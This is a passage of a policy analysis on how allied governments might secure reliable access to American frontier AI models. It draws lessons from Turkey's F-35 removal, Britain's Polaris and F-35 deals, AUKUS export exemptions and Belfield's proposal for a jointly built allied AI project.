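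Turkey never took home an F-35. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026), six that it owns are reportedly still in storage in the United States, which apparently also still has the $1.4 billion Turkey paid. The US Air Force bought eight others that Lockheed Martin had built for Turkey. Defense News' *It's official US Air Force to buy Turkish F-35s* (2020) puts that contract at $862 million, which also covers six jets built for the Air Force.

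Replacing Turkey's suppliers took longer than removing Turkey as an F-35 customer. In June 2019 the Pentagon counted 937 parts made by Turkish companies, about 400 of which had no other supplier. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2020) gives a total of 1,005 for the airframe and engine. By December 2019 the program had found new suppliers for all of them, though about 15 parts were not yet being produced fast enough. The Pentagon had planned to end Turkish work by March 2020, but to avoid delays and extra costs it kept buying Turkish parts for about three years after Turkey's removal, for aircraft due for delivery through 2022.

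Turkey lost more than $9 billion in expected work. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that moving the supply chain would cost the United States between $500 million and $600 million. Comparing these figures overstates how uneven the damage was, because the $9 billion is revenue over the life of the program, and Turkish firms would have spent much of it making the parts. Still, the production work gave Turkey little protection, since it slowed Turkey's removal from the program but did not prevent it. An ally that hosts data centers for American AI companies should expect about the same protection.

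In December 2020 the United States also imposed sanctions on Turkey's defense procurement agency. Turkey's foreign minister reportedly said in 2025 that the sanctions had obstructed the purchase of about $20 billion in spare parts for its F-16s. The minister wanted the sanctions lifted, so he had reason to stress the damage. Turkey could still send F-16s to northern Cyprus in March 2026, so the sanctions had not grounded the fleet.

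Turkey has tried to reduce its dependence by developing its own fighter, the Kaan, but current versions use American engines. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly notified Congress of a plan to license the sale of about 80 engines, and nine House members sponsored a resolution to block it. An ally that trains its own AI model on American chips could be in a similar position.

On December 1, 2026, President Trump said that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" its S-400s so that it could buy F-35s (Holland and Pamuk (2026), *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses*). Turkey's defense minister, Yaşar Güler, wants the original order of 100 aircraft on the original terms (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*). But the State Department told Newdick (2026) that its position had not changed (*Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On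 Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*), and nobody has announced where the S-400s will go. A December 2019 law requires the administration to certify that Turkey no longer has them and then wait 90 days, so Turkey cannot receive an F-35 before March 2027 unless Congress changes the law.

Turkey faces stricter conditions for returning to the F-35 program than it did for staying in it. In June 2019 it only had to give up its purchase of the Russian S-400 system. It must now dispose of the system, promise not to acquire it again, and show that it has bought no other Russian equipment that endangers the F-35. Cutting off an ally also gives people with unrelated complaints a chance to add their objections. Some members of Congress object to President Erdogan's treatment of his opponents, and Israel and Greece have lobbied against a sale.

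### What Britain was promised in 2006

Before any country had bought an F-35, Britain wanted the software codes that would let it adapt and repair the aircraft without American technicians, but the United States was reluctant to share them. Britain was preparing to abandon the project and its planned purchase of 150 aircraft at $104 million each, according to AFP's *Bush Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006). Withdrawal would have cost Lockheed Martin and its partners a sale of more than $15 billion.

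On May 26, 2006, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced a settlement. They agreed that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft and would keep "operational sovereignty" over it (White House, 2006). They also agreed to protect the sensitive technologies inside it. Their statement did not specify which codes Britain would get or who would resolve conflicts between those two commitments.

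The House of Commons Defence Committee advised the government not to sign the next agreement without firm guarantees. If the government had not received them by the end of the year, the committee said, it should put most of its effort into a "Plan B", an alternative aircraft. FlightGlobal reported that Britain had already spent £560 million on the program. On December 12 the defense procurement minister, Lord Drayson, signed the agreement, which covered production, support and further development. FlightGlobal quotes him as saying that Britain had received "the necessary assurances".

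The aviation journalist Bill Sweetman, in a post that TWZ reproduces, wrote that Britain had also asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the aircraft's mission data, and that the United States finally refused in 2009. This is one journalist's account, but it fits the Air Force's description of the American unit that prepares British mission data. Britain had lost much of its bargaining power by 2009, because leaving would have meant writing off more money and starting late on another aircraft.

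An ally negotiating over AI should therefore settle the details before its hospitals and ministries come to rely on the model. A promise of "assured access" is as vague as a promise of operational sovereignty. The ally should ask which models the promise covers, who can suspend access, and what the ally may do without the provider's help.

### The Polaris Sales Agreement

Britain obtained a much more durable promise for its nuclear missiles after the United States canceled one that Britain was relying on. In 1960 Britain had canceled its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, and chosen Skybolt, an American missile that British bombers would carry. The Kennedy administration canceled Skybolt in 1962 because it was expensive and had failed its tests, not because of any quarrel with Britain.

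Prime Minister Harold Macmillan met President Kennedy in Nassau that December and secured Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The two governments signed the Polaris Sales Agreement in April 1963. Under it, the United States sells Britain the missiles, equipment and continuing support, while Britain builds the submarines and warheads. In the early 1980s the governments extended the agreement to Polaris's successor, Trident, which Britain still uses. A group of officials from both countries oversees the work.

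The British government maintains that the prime minister can order a nuclear launch without American permission or codes, so the United States could not stop a submarine on patrol from firing. But Britain draws its Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy in Georgia and returns them there for maintenance. The Trident Commission, an independent panel of former British ministers, officers and diplomats, judged in 2014 that without any American cooperation the force would probably last months rather than years.

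No court could make the United States keep supplying Britain with the missiles. The agreement has lasted more than 60 years, probably because both governments want it to and because breaking it would alarm other allies that depend on American protection. Britain could have avoided this dependence by developing its own missiles, as France did at much greater expense.

Two features of the agreement would help an ally that wants long-term access to AI. First, the governments extended it to a new missile when the old one became outdated, and an AI agreement would need to cover new models far more often. Second, Britain always has working missiles in its submarines, so it would have some months to respond if relations broke down. An ally with hosted access to a model would have no such reserve. Most allies would also struggle to get terms this good, since the United States has made such an arrangement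 for nuclear missiles with only one country.

### The supposed F-35 "kill switch"

In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. Newspapers in several European countries then asked whether the United States could also disable their countries' F-35s remotely. Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* traces the idea to an unsupported rumor on social media. Belgium's defense chief said there was no indication that a remote shutdown was possible, and the Swiss defense ministry ruled it out. On March 18 the Pentagon office that runs the program said, "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense (2025) reports that by then two allies were publicly reconsidering which fighters to buy.

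Nobody has produced evidence of such a device, though hundreds of the aircraft are in service. The denials are not conclusive, because they come from the seller, the program's managers and governments that chose the aircraft, and foreign users cannot open its sealed components to check. But the dependence on parts, maintenance and mission data is on the public record, and the United States could exploit it without a hidden device by no longer supplying them.

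TWZ also speculates that the United States could send harmful data through the F-35's logistics network, though it notes that this would breach the contract and might endanger other users' aircraft. Switzerland says it needs no one's consent to use its F-35s. That may be true, but the documented problem is whether the aircraft will still be fit to fly a year after support ends.

Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, accepts that the dependence is real but doubts that it is Europe's main problem. European air forces also rely on the United States for satellites, long-range communications and many of their munitions. Bronk estimates that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

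By 2026 the same fear had spread to AI. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution*, a commentary published by the Washington think tank CNAS in April 2026, before the June cutoff, noted that foreign governments worried about "kill switches" in American technology, but acknowledged that the worry might be overblown.

### Why losing hosted AI is different

A cutoff of hosted access takes effect at once, because the ally has no spare parts to use up and no aircraft to strip for more. Leicht points out that a country cannot stockpile AI capability as it can oil. The ally does keep the work the model has already done. If a cybersecurity agency had used Mythos 5 to find and fix 200 flaws, those flaws would stay fixed after a cutoff, but the agency could no longer use the model to look for others.

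Turkey had more than two years of warning, knew exactly which purchase would make it lose the F-35, and could have changed its mind until the last week. Allied users of Fable 5 had no warning and had done nothing they could reverse to keep their access. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that even Anthropic complained that the order "did not provide specific details" of the security concern.

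Leicht calls a complete cutoff a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. That is a good reason to doubt that Washington would use one to put pressure on an ally. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a cutoff like the one in June could happen again, since officials were then trying to solve a problem with one company and allies were not the target.

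Dependence on AI is easier to manage in one respect, because a ministry that has prepared properly can switch to another model in days, while an air force may need ten years to replace a fighter. In June, Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available. A replacement might be almost as good for drafting letters, but the ally might have no equivalent for finding software flaws, especially if the best alternatives are also American and the US government restricts them too.

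### Notice, stated grounds and graduated measures

Even arms buyers don't get an absolute guarantee against being cut off. The Arms Export Control Act requires every government-to-government sales contract to let the United States cancel or suspend it in unusual or compelling circumstances if the national interest demands it. An ally can more realistically ask for limits on how the United States uses its power to cut off AI access than for a guarantee that it never will. The US government would have to agree to these limits, because no company can promise them.

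A notice period is the simplest limit on the supplier's power to cut off access. With 30 days' notice, allies might never have lost access in June, because the dispute ended within 18 days. The drawback is that a suspected flaw would stay open to misuse for up to a month. That risk is small for the named staff of an allied hospital and much larger for anonymous public accounts, so the notice period could cover only named users. Washington would also want an exception for emergencies. The agreement could restrict that exception to users whom officials suspect of theft or misuse, and require a written explanation within three days.

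An ally would know at once if the United States broke this promise, but it could do little more than protest unless Congress had written the notice period into law. If a company suspended service for its own reasons, the ally could claim compensation from the company. The Turkish case suggests that a law protecting allied access could restrain a president. President Trump has been openly willing to sell Turkey F-35s, but the 2019 statute is still an obstacle. A later Congress could, however, repeal a law that protected allies.

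The agreement should also list the grounds for suspension, such as sharing accounts, concealing a theft or using the model for attacks. It should treat flaws in the model itself separately, because the ally is not at fault, and require the provider to restore access as soon as it has fixed the flaw, with no further conditions. These terms would prevent the United States from threatening an ally's access during, say, a trade dispute. The ally wants this protection, but the United States might consider it a serious loss.

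Stated grounds are harder to enforce than a notice period because officials can stretch "national security" to cover almost anything and keep the evidence secret. Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security risks of AI models, with emergency powers designed for the purpose and, eventually, mutual recognition of findings among allies. Such an agency could still give in to political pressure, which Rasser acknowledges as the likely objection. But an ally could ask its own AI security institute to check a reasoned finding, which it could not do with a letter that omits the details.

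Graduated measures would burden the supplier least. Before the Pentagon removed Turkey from the F-35 program, it took several smaller steps, such as leaving Turkey out of a meeting of the program's leaders and updating the governing documents without it. An AI provider could begin by monitoring more closely, then limit the number of requests, send sensitive questions to an older model, and suspend individual accounts before whole organizations. Fable 5 already sends some questions to an older model, so the technical means exist. An ally could check the record to see whether the United States had tried a milder measure first. But it would have trouble proving that the milder measure would have been enough, and officials in a hurry will usually think it would not.

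### Protected uses

An ally could ask the United States to exempt certain uses, such as hospitals, emergency services and power grid defense, from any general cutoff. The Commerce Department made a similar exemption for listed American organizations in late June. A list of allied organizations, agreed in advance, would work the same way.

How much control the United States would give up by exempting a user depends on what the model is used for. A hospital that summarizes patient records gives an attacker little of value, so the United States could exempt it with almost no risk. A team that defends a power grid needs a model that is good at finding ways to break in, which may be the ability that worries officials. For such users, the agreement could guarantee the most recent version that testers had found safe, rather than the newest one.

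The list would have to stay short, because American officials would stop taking the exemption seriously if the ally registered every ministry as an emergency service. The promise would be more credible than a general guarantee of access, because the United States would give up less and would be embarrassed to cut off a named hospital. That embarrassment might not be enough to prevent a cutoff in a real crisis between the two governments.

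### Weights in escrow

Software buyers sometimes have a third party hold a program's source code and release it if the seller goes bankrupt. This arrangement, called escrow, could also apply to model weights. The provider would store an encrypted copy in a secure data center in the allied country. Three parties, for example the provider, the ally and a neutral institution, would each hold part of the key, and any two could unlock the copy. They would do so only if the ally had lost access for a set time and none of the agreed grounds for cutting it off applied.

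Escrow would take more control from the supplier than any other assurance. The stored copy would be a target for thieves from the first day, and the United States could never get the weights back after a release. Unlocking them might also be an illegal export. How well the escrow protects the ally depends on where the neutral institution is. If the institution is subject to American law, the US government can forbid it to release its part of the key, and the escrow protects the ally only against a company's failure. An institution outside American reach would also protect the ally against a cutoff by the US government, which would probably refuse to allow the arrangement for a frontier model for that reason.

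A more acceptable version would cover an older model, perhaps one that developers elsewhere had already matched. The ally could then use the model for a while without help, much as Britain can use its missiles at sea. It would need enough computing power to run the model, engineers who had practiced running it, and the filters and other software that make it usable. The provider would also have to replace the deposit regularly, because a copy two years out of date might be of little use against attackers with current models.

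### A weaker domestic fallback

The only protection an ally can have without an American promise is its own fallback, a less capable model running on computers it controls. In a cutoff, the ally would switch its most important services to that model. The United States would give up no formal control, but it would lose some leverage and its companies might lose some sales.

Leicht suggests that European countries could share such a fallback by keeping a developer like the French company Mistral in business, but warns that governments tend to protect national champions by pushing public offices to use their products. Those offices would then have worse tools every day as insurance against a rare event. A ministry could instead keep using the better American model and switch to the fallback for a day every few months to find out which tasks fail.

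Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are a cheaper option. CNAS recommends that the United States offer tested ones to countries that want more control, and accepts that this weakens American safeguards. Nobody can withdraw a copy that the ally has already downloaded. The supply of better versions is less certain, and CNAS has pointed to draft Chinese export controls that may signal a retreat from publishing weights.

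A domestic fallback is vulnerable if all of it is in one place. Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates knocked out two of Amazon's three data centers in the region and disrupted banking and payments. Emirati rules on keeping data in the country had limited the use of backups abroad. An ally would be safer with a second copy of its fallback in a neighboring country, under an agreement that lets either government use the other's computers in an emergency.

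## Sharing with a group: partner tiers, license exemptions and joint programs

Two neighboring countries that share backup computers must agree whose hospitals come first when capacity runs short. Larger groups of allies have had to settle similar questions about weapons, and proposals for sharing frontier AI draw on two of their arrangements. In the F-35 program, the United States ranked its partners by how much they paid. Under AUKUS, its security partnership with Australia and Britain, it dropped many license requirements for both countries once their export laws were like its own.

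### What the F-35 partners paid and received

Eight foreign governments joined the Joint Strike Fighter program, which produced the F-35, while the aircraft was still in development. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), each government signed an agreement with the Pentagon, and the size of its contribution determined which of three levels it was placed on. When the report came out, officials expected the main development phase to take about ten years and cost $33.1 billion.

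| Partner | Level | Cash contribution | Share of development cost | Planned aircraft | Staff in the program office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | I | $2,056 million | 6.2% | 150 | 10 |
| Italy | II | $1,028 million | 3.1% | 131 | 5 |
| Netherlands | II | $800 million | 2.4% | 85 | 3 |
| Turkey | III | $175 million | 0.5% | 100 | 1 |
| Australia | III | $144 million | 0.4% | 100 | 1 |
| Norway | III | $122 million | 0.4% | 48 | 1 |
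| Denmark | III | $110 million | 0.3% | 48 | 1 |
| Canada | III | $100 million | 0.3% | 60 | 1 |

Partners that paid for a higher level mainly got more influence. Britain's staff included the deputy director of the systems engineering team. Britain also took part in choosing the main contractor and got its own military needs into the aircraft's requirements, on which Level III partners had no direct vote. But staff from every level could read most of the same unclassified documents, so a Level III partner could see much of what Britain saw for less than a tenth of the price.

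Each partner's right to use that information depended on its level. Britain could use program data for work on any version of the F-35, and the Netherlands could use it for the conventional version and for its F-16s. Level III partners could use it only for the development project itself. All partners would receive their aircraft before later foreign buyers, in an order based on their contributions. Level I and II partners also did not have to pay the charge for past development that the United States normally adds to the price, while Level III partners would need a waiver to avoid it.

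Israel and Singapore each paid about $50 million to join at a lower level. They had no staff in the program office and received limited information, but they could study whether the aircraft suited them and ask to buy a version of it.

The Pentagon wanted about 10 percent of the development cost from Britain, 5 percent from each Level II partner and 1 to 2 percent from each Level III partner, but none of them met its target. Britain did not have the funds, so the Pentagon accepted less in return for concessions on matters such as sales to third countries. Because Britain had signed first, the Pentagon then lowered its targets for everyone else in proportion. If the United States negotiates access to AI with one ally at a time, later allies will probably ask for the first one's discount too.

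A country's level depended on how much it paid, while separate disclosure reviews determined which secrets it could see. Turkey was on the same level as Australia and Norway until the United States removed it from the program for buying a Russian air defense system. An AI program would also need to separate access from payment, because a government that can pay for a data center may still be unable to protect model weights.

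### Competition in place of offsets

The European F-16 partners had secured a fixed share of the work, but the Joint Strike Fighter agreements guaranteed partners none. Lockheed Martin was to award contracts by competition wherever practical, based on what the Pentagon called "best value". Officials blamed guaranteed work shares for delays and extra costs on an earlier joint program, the Medium Extended Air Defense System.

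Partner governments accepted competition but still expected a return. Some told GAO that political support at home would depend on winning contracts worth at least about as much as they had contributed. Most had a clause that let them withdraw if their industry did badly. Lockheed Martin therefore signed side agreements with some governments and suppliers, setting out what they could bid for and what it might be worth. In at least one case, it promised specific work that covered much of what the country expected. These agreements gave the partners something close to an offset, again promised by the company. Pentagon officials supported the agreements but said they did not know what was in them.

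In an early GAO count of the development contracts, American firms had $10.4 billion, or 73.9 percent of the total. Firms in the eight partner countries had $3.6 billion, or 25.8 percent, which was about 80 cents of work for each dollar their governments had contributed in cash. Firms everywhere else had 0.3 percent, so a company's chances were clearly far better if its government had joined. The count leaves out contracts further down the supply chain and doesn't break down the partners' share by country. Britain probably had much of that share, since BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce had major roles.

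A joint AI program run on the same principle might buy little from most of its members, because few countries make advanced chips or run very large data centers. Those members' governments would then ask the lead company for private assurances, as the F-35 partners did. They would do better to put any promised work in the main agreement, where the other members could see it and object.

### Who paid when costs rose

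Between 1996 and 2003, the estimated cost of the main development phase rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion. The partners did not have to pay any of the increase, because their contributions were fixed and the United States could not raise them without their consent. A partner paid extra only for something it alone wanted, such as fitting its own missile. The Pentagon had to wait for the next agreement, in which it could give an uncooperative partner worse terms or leave it out.

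The partners could still lose money, because each F-35 would cost more for everyone if the United States cut its order. They also had little control over delays, which mattered to Britain because it was building an aircraft carrier for 2012 and needed jets to put on it.

The cost of developing and buying F-35s has kept rising. Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026) reports that the Pentagon now expects to spend $536.3 billion on its jets, up from $485.2 billion in a 2024 report. About $19 billion of the increase is for development, and most of the rest is for procurement, including spare parts and a new radar. The radar is so late that the Pentagon has accepted some jets without one. In 2025 GAO found that the major Block 4 upgrade was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late.

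Fixed contributions would likewise protect allies if a joint AI model went over budget, but delays would hurt them more than they hurt F-35 buyers, because models become outdated much faster than fighters. An ally should therefore pay in installments for access to models of a specified capability, rather than for a particular model that may be outdated by the time it arrives.

### Pressure on the release reviews

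Sharing with eight countries at once created a lot of paperwork. The program's early phase needed more than 400 export authorizations, and Lockheed Martin expected the next phase to need over 1,000. One partner said its companies had missed chances to bid because getting a license would have taken too long.

In October 2002 the State Department approved an umbrella license for the program. It let American firms make agreements with more than 200 suppliers in partner countries to share certain unclassified data, but not sensitive data on stealth, radar or engines. Companies worried about liability, so nobody used the license until March 2003. The department then approved the first agreement in four business days.

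The program also put pressure on reviewers to release more technology. The United States had promised its partners aircraft as similar to its own as disclosure policy allowed, and it sometimes sought exceptions to that policy to avoid developing separate versions. Some Pentagon officials confirmed that the program's goals had influenced decisions about releasing technology, although policy was supposed to limit those goals. In a joint AI program, governments should decide what they will withhold before anyone pays, since reviewers will find it hard to refuse a partner that has already contributed a billion dollars.

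### The AUKUS exemption

The AUKUS exemption covers most defense trade among three countries, whereas the umbrella license covered one aircraft. In December 2023 Congress told the administration to exempt Australia and Britain from State Department licensing if they had export controls comparable to American ones and offered the United States a similar exemption. The department decided in April 2024 that they did not yet qualify. It certified both in August, and the exemption took effect on September 1.

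Suppose a company in Adelaide needs drawings for an American sonar part. The American exporter checks that the Australian and American governments have vetted the company as an authorized user, and that the drawings are not on the Excluded Technology List, which includes long-range missile systems. If the drawings will stay within Australia, Britain and the United States, the exporter can send them without a license but must keep a record. The Adelaide company still needs American consent to pass them to a supplier in Japan. Sales large enough to require notice to Congress also need a license.

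Australia had to change its law to qualify. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act made it an offense for Australians to do three things without a permit: give controlled technology to certain foreigners inside Australia, pass on controlled goods previously exported from Australia, and provide some defense services to foreigners abroad. The act exempts dealings with Britain and the United States. Scientists had warned that the rules would burden laboratories that employ foreigners. Britain had already passed a National Security Act in 2023, which created new offenses for disclosing protected information and trade secrets to foreign powers. It also issued a general license for exports to Australia and the United States.

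The Australian government predicted that its side of the arrangement would remove the need for about 900 permits, on exports worth A$5 billion a year. It expected the American exemption to cover more than 70 percent of the US defense exports that had needed a State Department license. Both figures are forecasts of what the rules would cover and don't measure what companies sent.

The evidence since then is less encouraging. Sofi (2026), in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out*, reports continuing industry worries that harsh penalties for small mistakes could outweigh the benefits, especially for start-ups. Sofi also cites the analysts Peter Dean and Alice Nason, who argued in June 2025 that the partners were treating regulatory reform as progress while their joint technology work had delivered no capabilities. Their criticism was of the wider program,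 and the exemption was only nine months old, but it is a fair warning that permission to share technology does not produce any.

A similar exemption for AI could work well. The three governments could keep one list of authorized users and another of capabilities that still need a license, such as a model's full ability to carry out cyberattacks. The burden would fall on the ally. If Australia had to adopt the American definition of a foreign person, for example, a university in Melbourne might have to deny its Indian doctoral students access to a model that their supervisor could use.

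An AI exemption would also need protection from sudden orders. The Commerce Department, which claims authority over AI models, dropped most of its own license requirements for Australia and Britain in April 2024, but its June 2026 letter to Anthropic still applied to Australians and Britons along with everyone else. The exemption would have to state that such letters do not apply to authorized users, or apply to them only after notice.

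### Belfield's proposal for an allied project

License exemptions make it easier to share what one country has built. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States, other democracies and leading AI companies build frontier models together.

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. European governments pooled their money for CERN when particle accelerators became too expensive for small countries, and Belfield expects the cost of training frontier models to rise similarly. But rival states can take part in CERN because its research has few military uses, while a frontier model has great military value and is worth stealing. Belfield therefore considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and finds the Joint Strike Fighter a better analogy. One government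 leads that program and a private company does most of the work, while allies share the costs in return for limited access.

The project would begin with a pilot in which members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a computing cluster and train one model. If that went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. This would lead private developers to join. Members could use the model over a network, or licensed organizations in each country could hold the model's weights under supervision.

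Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties.

| What the project should achieve | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public acceptance as fair | Allied | National | Private |
| Protection against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Thorough testing before release | Allied | National | Private |
| No harmful race with rivals | Allied | Private | National |
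| Low risk of violent conflict | Allied | Private | National |
| Little chance of abuse by its owners | Allied | Private | National |
| A realistic prospect of happening | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project does well because several elected governments would have to agree to its decisions. They would debate the risks in public, and no leader could easily use the model in secret against opponents at home or launch a surprise attack abroad. The project would also have a large lead over its rivals, which would give it time to work on safety.

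These ranks are Belfield's own judgments, offered as a contribution to a debate. Adding them up would be misleading, even though the allied project would come out ahead with 10 points against 16 for each alternative (lower is better). Avoiding a race overlaps with avoiding conflict, so the allied project would get credit twice for much the same thing. Feasibility would count as only one property in seven, although a project that never starts has none of the other advantages. The allied project's first place for avoiding conflict is also open to question. China might be less afraid of a surprise attack from a coalition, but more afraid of being left behind by one that controlled nearly all the advanced chips.

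### The $400 billion figure

Belfield gives the Joint Strike Fighter's "initial R&D cost" as $400 billion and compares it with the cost of a computing cluster for a training run that might be possible by 2030. That figure is probably the program's total acquisition cost, which includes buying the aircraft for the American forces. GAO reported a new estimate of $395.7 billion for that total in 2012. In 2003 it had put the main development phase at $33.1 billion.

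The mistake weakens the analogy, because the eight partners contributed only $4.5 billion in cash toward development. If allies paid the same 13.7 percent share of a $400 billion cluster, they would owe about $55 billion, or 12 times as much. Governments also buy fighters over decades and get an aircraft for each payment, whereas a cluster needs most of its money before anyone knows how good the model will be. Belfield's plan to expand in stages would reduce this risk, but the F-35 is not evidence that allies will share a cost this large.

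Washington may not need its allies' money. According to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion in private investment in 2025. Allies have a stronger position as suppliers. Belfield points to chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, chips from Taiwan, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. If Washington excluded these countries, they could threaten to build a model together. Belfield admits the threat is only partly credible, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection against China.

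Higher partner levels bought influence, wider rights to data and earlier delivery. Belfield writes instead that the levels reflect a country's ability to bid for contracts, but GAO describes a competition in which, according to Lockheed Martin, a supplier's nationality did not matter.

### Who would control an allied project

Belfield considers having members decide by unanimity, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by contribution. Each could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so Belfield expects the US government to decide after informing and consulting the others. Allies would bargain over terms before joining, raise concerns later, and leave if they were unhappy.

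An ally has little leverage in threatening to leave once it has paid. Belfield would put the clusters in the United States for security reasons, so an ally that left would leave its investment behind. The option to stop paying before each new cluster would help somewhat. The F-35's Level III partners had about as little formal power, but they were due to receive aircraft on their own bases. Members of an AI project would need something equivalent, such as a right to keep using the models they helped pay for.

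The United States has its own reason for caution, since each additional member gives spies another way in. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen. Belfield answers that several of the other atomic spies were Americans and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies. American agencies would run the project's security, with background checks, windowless rooms and a ban on personal phones. These measures would drive away some researchers and slow down the rest.

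The Manhattan Project is also a warning for allies. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists but had no part in the decisions and could not get the bomb from the United States afterward. Sofi, by contrast, presents the project as proof that pooling allied scientists wins wars.

### Tiers with duties on both sides

Chicago Policy Review expects a looser arrangement, in which American companies keep building the models and Washington influences who gets which version. It calls the result "export-grade intelligence". The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into groups, and the new arrangement would also vary the model itself. Japan might get a more capable version than a less trusted partner, and get it sooner, with a firmer guarantee of keeping it.

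The article compares hosted models to defense exports but argues that a fighter is "largely fixed once delivered", whereas a provider can keep changing a model. This understates how much an F-35 depends on American software and mission data, though a provider can certainly change a model faster.

Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington agree on a framework with its allies before improvised restrictions become permanent. The framework should specify what determines each ally's level of access, when the United States may restrict it, and what protects allies from a sudden cutoff. In return, allies with better access would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the model and limit onward transfer. The United States would cut off an ally only in an emergency, not as a routine means of pressure.

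This is more feasible in the near term than Belfield's plan, since nobody has to build anything. The duties resemble those arms buyers already accept. But the article does not explain who would judge whether an emergency was real. If Washington alone decides, an ally would have met all its obligations in return for a promise it could not enforce.

Other proposals would start with a list of countries. The United States Studies Centre wants trusted allies to have priority for the most powerful models, and notes that Britain is reportedly lobbying for a whitelist of countries that would get future ones. Alternatively, it suggests reserving these models for national security agencies and vetted organizations. A whitelist is simpler and gives the ally's government a clear status, but it treats a careless company in a listed country better than a careful one elsewhere. The AUKUS exemption avoids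 this problem by requiring approval of both the country and the user.

Perhaps neither version will become formal policy. The centre quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, who expects an American licensing system that is "informal, with no consistent rules". Under such a system, an ally would have no published conditions to meet and no status to defend.

### American government computers for AUKUS

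Sofi, who wrote before the June cutoff, is more concerned with the computers for training new models than with finished ones. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which opens the Energy Department's supercomputers to AI research. By December the department had agreements with 24 organizations, all American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The order has only one sentence on foreign partners, about exploring cooperation "to the extent appropriate".

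Australia and Britain could build their own machines or rent commercial ones. Britain plans a very large supercomputer for 2027, and Australia expects a cloud service for top-secret data from Amazon in the same year. Sofi argues that this duplicates work and uses money that might be better spent on quantum sensors or autonomous vehicles.

The proposal would give both countries the kind of research agreement that American companies already have. Officials would approve agreed priorities, such as quantum computing, in advance and review more exploratory work case by case. They would notify Congress when an ally wanted an especially large amount of computing time. The agreements would include end-use checks and a ban on transfers to third parties.

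Suppose the Australian navy used an American supercomputer to train a model that recognizes submarines from its sonar recordings. Sofi proposes that Australia keep control of the model and alone decide who else may have it. But Sofi also states that American arms regulations would apply to models trained this way, so Australia might need American consent to share its own model with Japan. An agreement would have to settle which principle applies, and Australia should get the answer before it uploads the recordings.

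Sofi also wants technical safeguards to keep American officials from seeing the data without permission. These would be hard to guarantee on American machines, although the Energy Department already keeps classified projects separate. Staffing is another obstacle. Australia and the United States do not recognize each other's security clearances, so both would have to vet every researcher.

Despite these problems, the proposal would teach allies' engineers to train large models, which access to a finished model would not. They would keep that experience even if the United States later cut off their access.

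### What happens to states left out

The arrangements differ most in how they treat countries that do not belong.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What members owe | Position of other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 program | The United States, with more influence for higher levels | A fixed contribution | They can buy later, after the partners |
| AUKUS exemption | The State Department, which certifies countries and sets the excluded list | Comparable export laws | They apply for ordinary licenses |
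| Belfield's allied project | The United States, after consulting members | Money, chips, energy or researchers | They may be unable to buy the best chips |
| Export-grade intelligence | Washington and the provider | Security standards, incident reports, control of users and transfers | They get weaker or later versions |
| Whitelist of allies | Washington | Not yet specified | They wait, or apply one organization at a time |
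| AUKUS access to Genesis | The Energy Department, with notice to Congress | End-use checks and no onward transfer | They build or rent their own computers |

Countries lost little in the end by staying out of the F-35 partnership. The aircraft now has 19 foreign customers, and at most eight of them helped pay for its development. The others waited longer and had no say in the design, but they avoided the early risk. Countries could also buy a European fighter instead.

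Belfield's plan would leave outsiders with fewer alternatives. If chipmakers sold their newest chips only to the project, a country outside it could neither use the best model nor train a rival. Belfield suggests that members might share some benefits with poorer countries in return for help preventing misuse. But these countries would have little bargaining power, and Belfield leaves the terms of such a deal to future research.

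Tiers would be milder but could still exclude useful partners. A whitelist limited to treaty allies would have kept India and Switzerland out of Anthropic's Glasswing program, leaving flaws in Indian or Swiss software open to attack in every country that uses it. Chicago Policy Review warns that broad or unpredictable restrictions could push countries toward Chinese suppliers.

Publishing the security standards and laws required to join an AI group would reduce both problems. When Australia and Britain failed to qualify for the AUKUS exemption in April 2024, they knew from the statute that they needed comparable controls and a matching exemption, and they qualified four months later. Countries outside an AI group would likewise know what they had to change to join. Switzerland, for example, could then decide whether access to the best models was worth adopting American rules on who may use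 them.

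## Whether licensed production has spread the technology it shared

Retransfer rules, inspections and membership tiers are all based on the assumption that a supplier can share a technology with one country and still control where it goes. Licensed production is a hard test of that assumption because the recipient gets both the drawings and years of practice using them. Some recipients have become competitors of the supplier country, while others have spent heavily and learned little.

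### The Su-27 and the J-11B

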